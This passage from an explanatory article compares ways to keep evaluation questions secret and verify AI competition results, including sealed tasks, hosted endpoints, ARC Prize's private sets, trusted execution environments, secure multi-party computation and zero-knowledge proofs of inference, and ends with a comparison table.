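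Cruz and Aji suggest a pilot with five to ten tasks and 1,000 to 5,000 items in total. If every item took the full 30 seconds allowed, one submission would occupy a machine for 8 to 42 hours. The steps in their timetable total 15 to 22 weeks.

They also discuss what could go wrong. A task might overlap with text already on the web or leak from the committee, so they want similarity checks and conflict-of-interest rules. Teams could still try many versions in private and enter only the best, although this should help less when they don't know the tasks in advance. A badly designed harness is a bigger danger than usual because it affects every score. Organisers who found a fault would have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission.

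Cruz and Aji concede that sealing the tasks can't rule out contamination and that a handful of tasks may happen to favour some models. The contest would also depend on trustworthy organisers and on authors willing to write good tasks for an event with no track record. The proposal is untested, so it is hard to say how serious these problems would be.

The Olympiad would also measure something different from MedHopQA. DMIS Lab built its system to find linked facts in Wikipedia, which it could not have done without knowing the task. Organisers who want to find the best way to answer medical questions have to announce that the questions will be medical. Cruz and Aji accept this and intend the Olympiad to add to shared tasks, not replace them.

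### Sending the questions to a hosted system

If the organisers send each question to a team's endpoint and allow 30 seconds for a reply, a person has almost no time to intervene. DMIS Lab could have entered MedHopQA this way, even with commercial models. The questions would still have reached the team, OpenAI and Google, but the team could not have reviewed the answers before submitting them.

The provider of a commercial model sees the whole test and could keep it. *TRUCE* cites a survey of research papers which found that 42% of the papers may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used services that did not rule out training on user input. The company received about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks this way, but it is unclear how many became training data.

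Organisers can ask for a contract that forbids the provider from training on their requests or requires it to delete them soon after answering. Either way, they have to trust the provider, since they can't inspect its storage. Cruz and Aji's safeguards for endpoints, such as a fixed version and a short test period, address the risk that the model might change during the test, rather than secrecy.

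ARC Prize plans for some leakage by dividing its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles into several sets. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models on their providers' servers, and a fully private set to test programs that run on Kaggle without an internet connection. Each provider tested receives the semi-private puzzles but not the solutions. If those puzzles leak, the private set is still secret.

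Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, also has a public and a private part. The company Scale AI goes further and keeps the test data for its SEAL leaderboards private, so outsiders can't look for faulty questions.

Organisers could also send decoys to an endpoint, so a provider that kept the questions would not know which ones to study. But with a pool ratio of 10, they would pay for ten times as many requests.

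### Locking the model and the test in one machine

Secure hardware can hide the questions from the provider as well. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. The processor encrypts the memory and signs an attestation, which identifies the software it has loaded. In a competition, the team would send its encrypted model and the organisers would send their encrypted questions. The protected area would decrypt both, run the test and release only the score.

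*TRUCE* describes a platform for private tests that offers this option. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took 1% longer per sample on an H100 in secure mode than in normal mode.

A later prototype was much slower. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks in a protected area of an Amazon server. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second there, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, 48 times the $0.12 cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an unprotected CPU with the GPU. Most of the gap arises because Amazon's protected area could not use a GPU.

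More recent measurements on GPUs are closer to those of *TRUCE*, but they disagree with each other. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their figures imply that secure mode needs 18% and 21% more machine time, respectively, for the same number of tokens. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found an overhead of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a low overhead.

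The largest model in these tests was Qwen3.5-397B, with 397 billion parameters. Secure mode reduced its speed by 11% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens, but by only 2% with 32,000.

The overhead also depends on the length of the answers. With a 229-billion-parameter model, Asad and Grunseid measured it at about 14% for outputs of 256 tokens and about 1% for outputs of 2,048. A system that answers in a few words would therefore lose more speed than one that reasons at length. Even at 21%, the 48 runs in the earlier example would need only 84 machine-hours on top of the original 400.

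None of these speed tests shows that the protection works. Wang and colleagues even switched off Secure Boot, a check on the software that loads when a machine starts. Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such systems. They suggest running the same test on hardware from different makers. A cheat would then have to break all of the systems to fake a result, but only one to steal the model or the questions.

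A company such as OpenAI could enter a model this way without showing anyone the weights, but a team that only rents the model could not enter it this way. A system that searches the web would have to send its queries out of the protected area, and those queries often reveal the question.

*TRUCE* also offers a method that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. In secure multi-party computation, the team and the organisers keep their data on their own machines and exchange scrambled messages until they have the result. With Llama 2 7B, this took 12.3 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long as normal. The two machines exchanged about 39 GB of data per sample, so a test of 1,000 questions would require about 39 TB. The fastest version also assumes that both sides run the agreed program, and a team that wants to cheat might not.

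### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a language model, the provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The provider then attaches a proof to each answer, showing that the committed model produced that answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

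These proofs help organisers check results, but they don't hide the questions, because whoever runs the model still receives them. If someone changed "12" to "7" in an answer file, they would have no valid proof for the new answer. The organisers would also have to check the prompts, because otherwise a team could look up the answer and put it in the prompt.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works with the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof confirms only the token that follows the window. Another setting covers every token of a reply, but tests less strictly whether the model would have chosen each one.

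*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary system takes to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95. Older systems are often slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds reported slowdowns of about 10 to 1,000 times.

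FlashProve may not hold the record for model size. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The proof system ran on CPUs, and its developers call the process computationally intensive.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including how the model picked each token and where it stopped. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, proving a 4,096-token request on a single GPU costs 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

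FlashProve and Sable both prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A team would have to enter this slightly weaker version.

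Proving only part of the calculation saves time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a run of Llama 2 70B that divided the calculation into 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. The whole-number calculation itself took 97.4% of the total time, which implies more than 13 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. Checking five parts would expose a team that had used a different model throughout, but it would usually miss a change to a single part.

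Song also checks only samples, but works with the model's normal arithmetic. At the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in a reply and still pass. That is good enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but in a competition, someone could change the final answer from "12" to "7" after long reasoning without being caught.

Full proofs are becoming affordable for simple systems. If each question took one 4,096-token request, proving all 10,000 MedHopQA answers with Sable would cost $640 and take one GPU almost 11 days. The organisers could instead ask for proofs of 100 answers picked at random after the deadline, which would take less than three hours. If a team had corrected 150 of its 10,000 answers by hand, the sample would have a 78% chance of including at least one corrected answer.

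Such proofs would not be feasible for the winning system. A single GPT-4o call in DMIS Lab's system could include 20,000 words of Wikipedia text, while Sable's longest test had 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words. Only OpenAI and Google could produce proofs for their models, and someone would still have to confirm that the search results were genuine.

### How the designs compare

Organisers can combine these methods, for example by using a pool of 2,000 questions and a 24-hour window. One person working for eight hours could then check 96 answers and raise the score of a system with a 30% error rate by 1.4 points. The same person could gain about as much in a week with MedHopQA's pool of 10,000, but the smaller pool would require only a fifth of the computing. At 30 seconds per question, the system would finish in 17 hours on one machine.

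| Design | Who can see the questions | Organisers' computing | Participants' computing | Commercial models | Can someone repeat the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Every team, but not which ones count | Almost none | The whole pool, ten times the scored test in MedHopQA | Yes | Only if the team can rerun its system |
| Code submission | The organisers | Every run | Little during the test | Only if the owner hands over the weights | Yes, the organisers can |
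| Short window | Every team, for 24 hours per phase in BioASQ | Almost none | The scored questions, against the clock | Yes | Only if the team can rerun its system |
| Fresh questions | Every team, once released | Almost none, but a lot of expert time | The scored questions | Yes | Yes, but the questions are no longer fresh |
| LLM Olympiad (proposed) | The organisers and endpoint operators, then everyone | Every run of a submitted model | Little, except for endpoints | Yes, ranked separately | Yes for submitted models, less reliably for endpoints |
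| Endpoint | The organisers and the provider | Little, but possibly request fees | The provider runs everything | Yes | While the same version stays online |
| Secure hardware | The organisers, if the protection holds | Every run, plus about 1% to 21% if well configured | Little during the test | Only if the owner loads the weights | Yes, with the same encrypted model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whoever runs the model | Seconds to check each proof | About 40 to 95 times a normal run in the newest systems | Only if the provider supplies proofs | Anyone can recheck the proof, but a new run needs the model |
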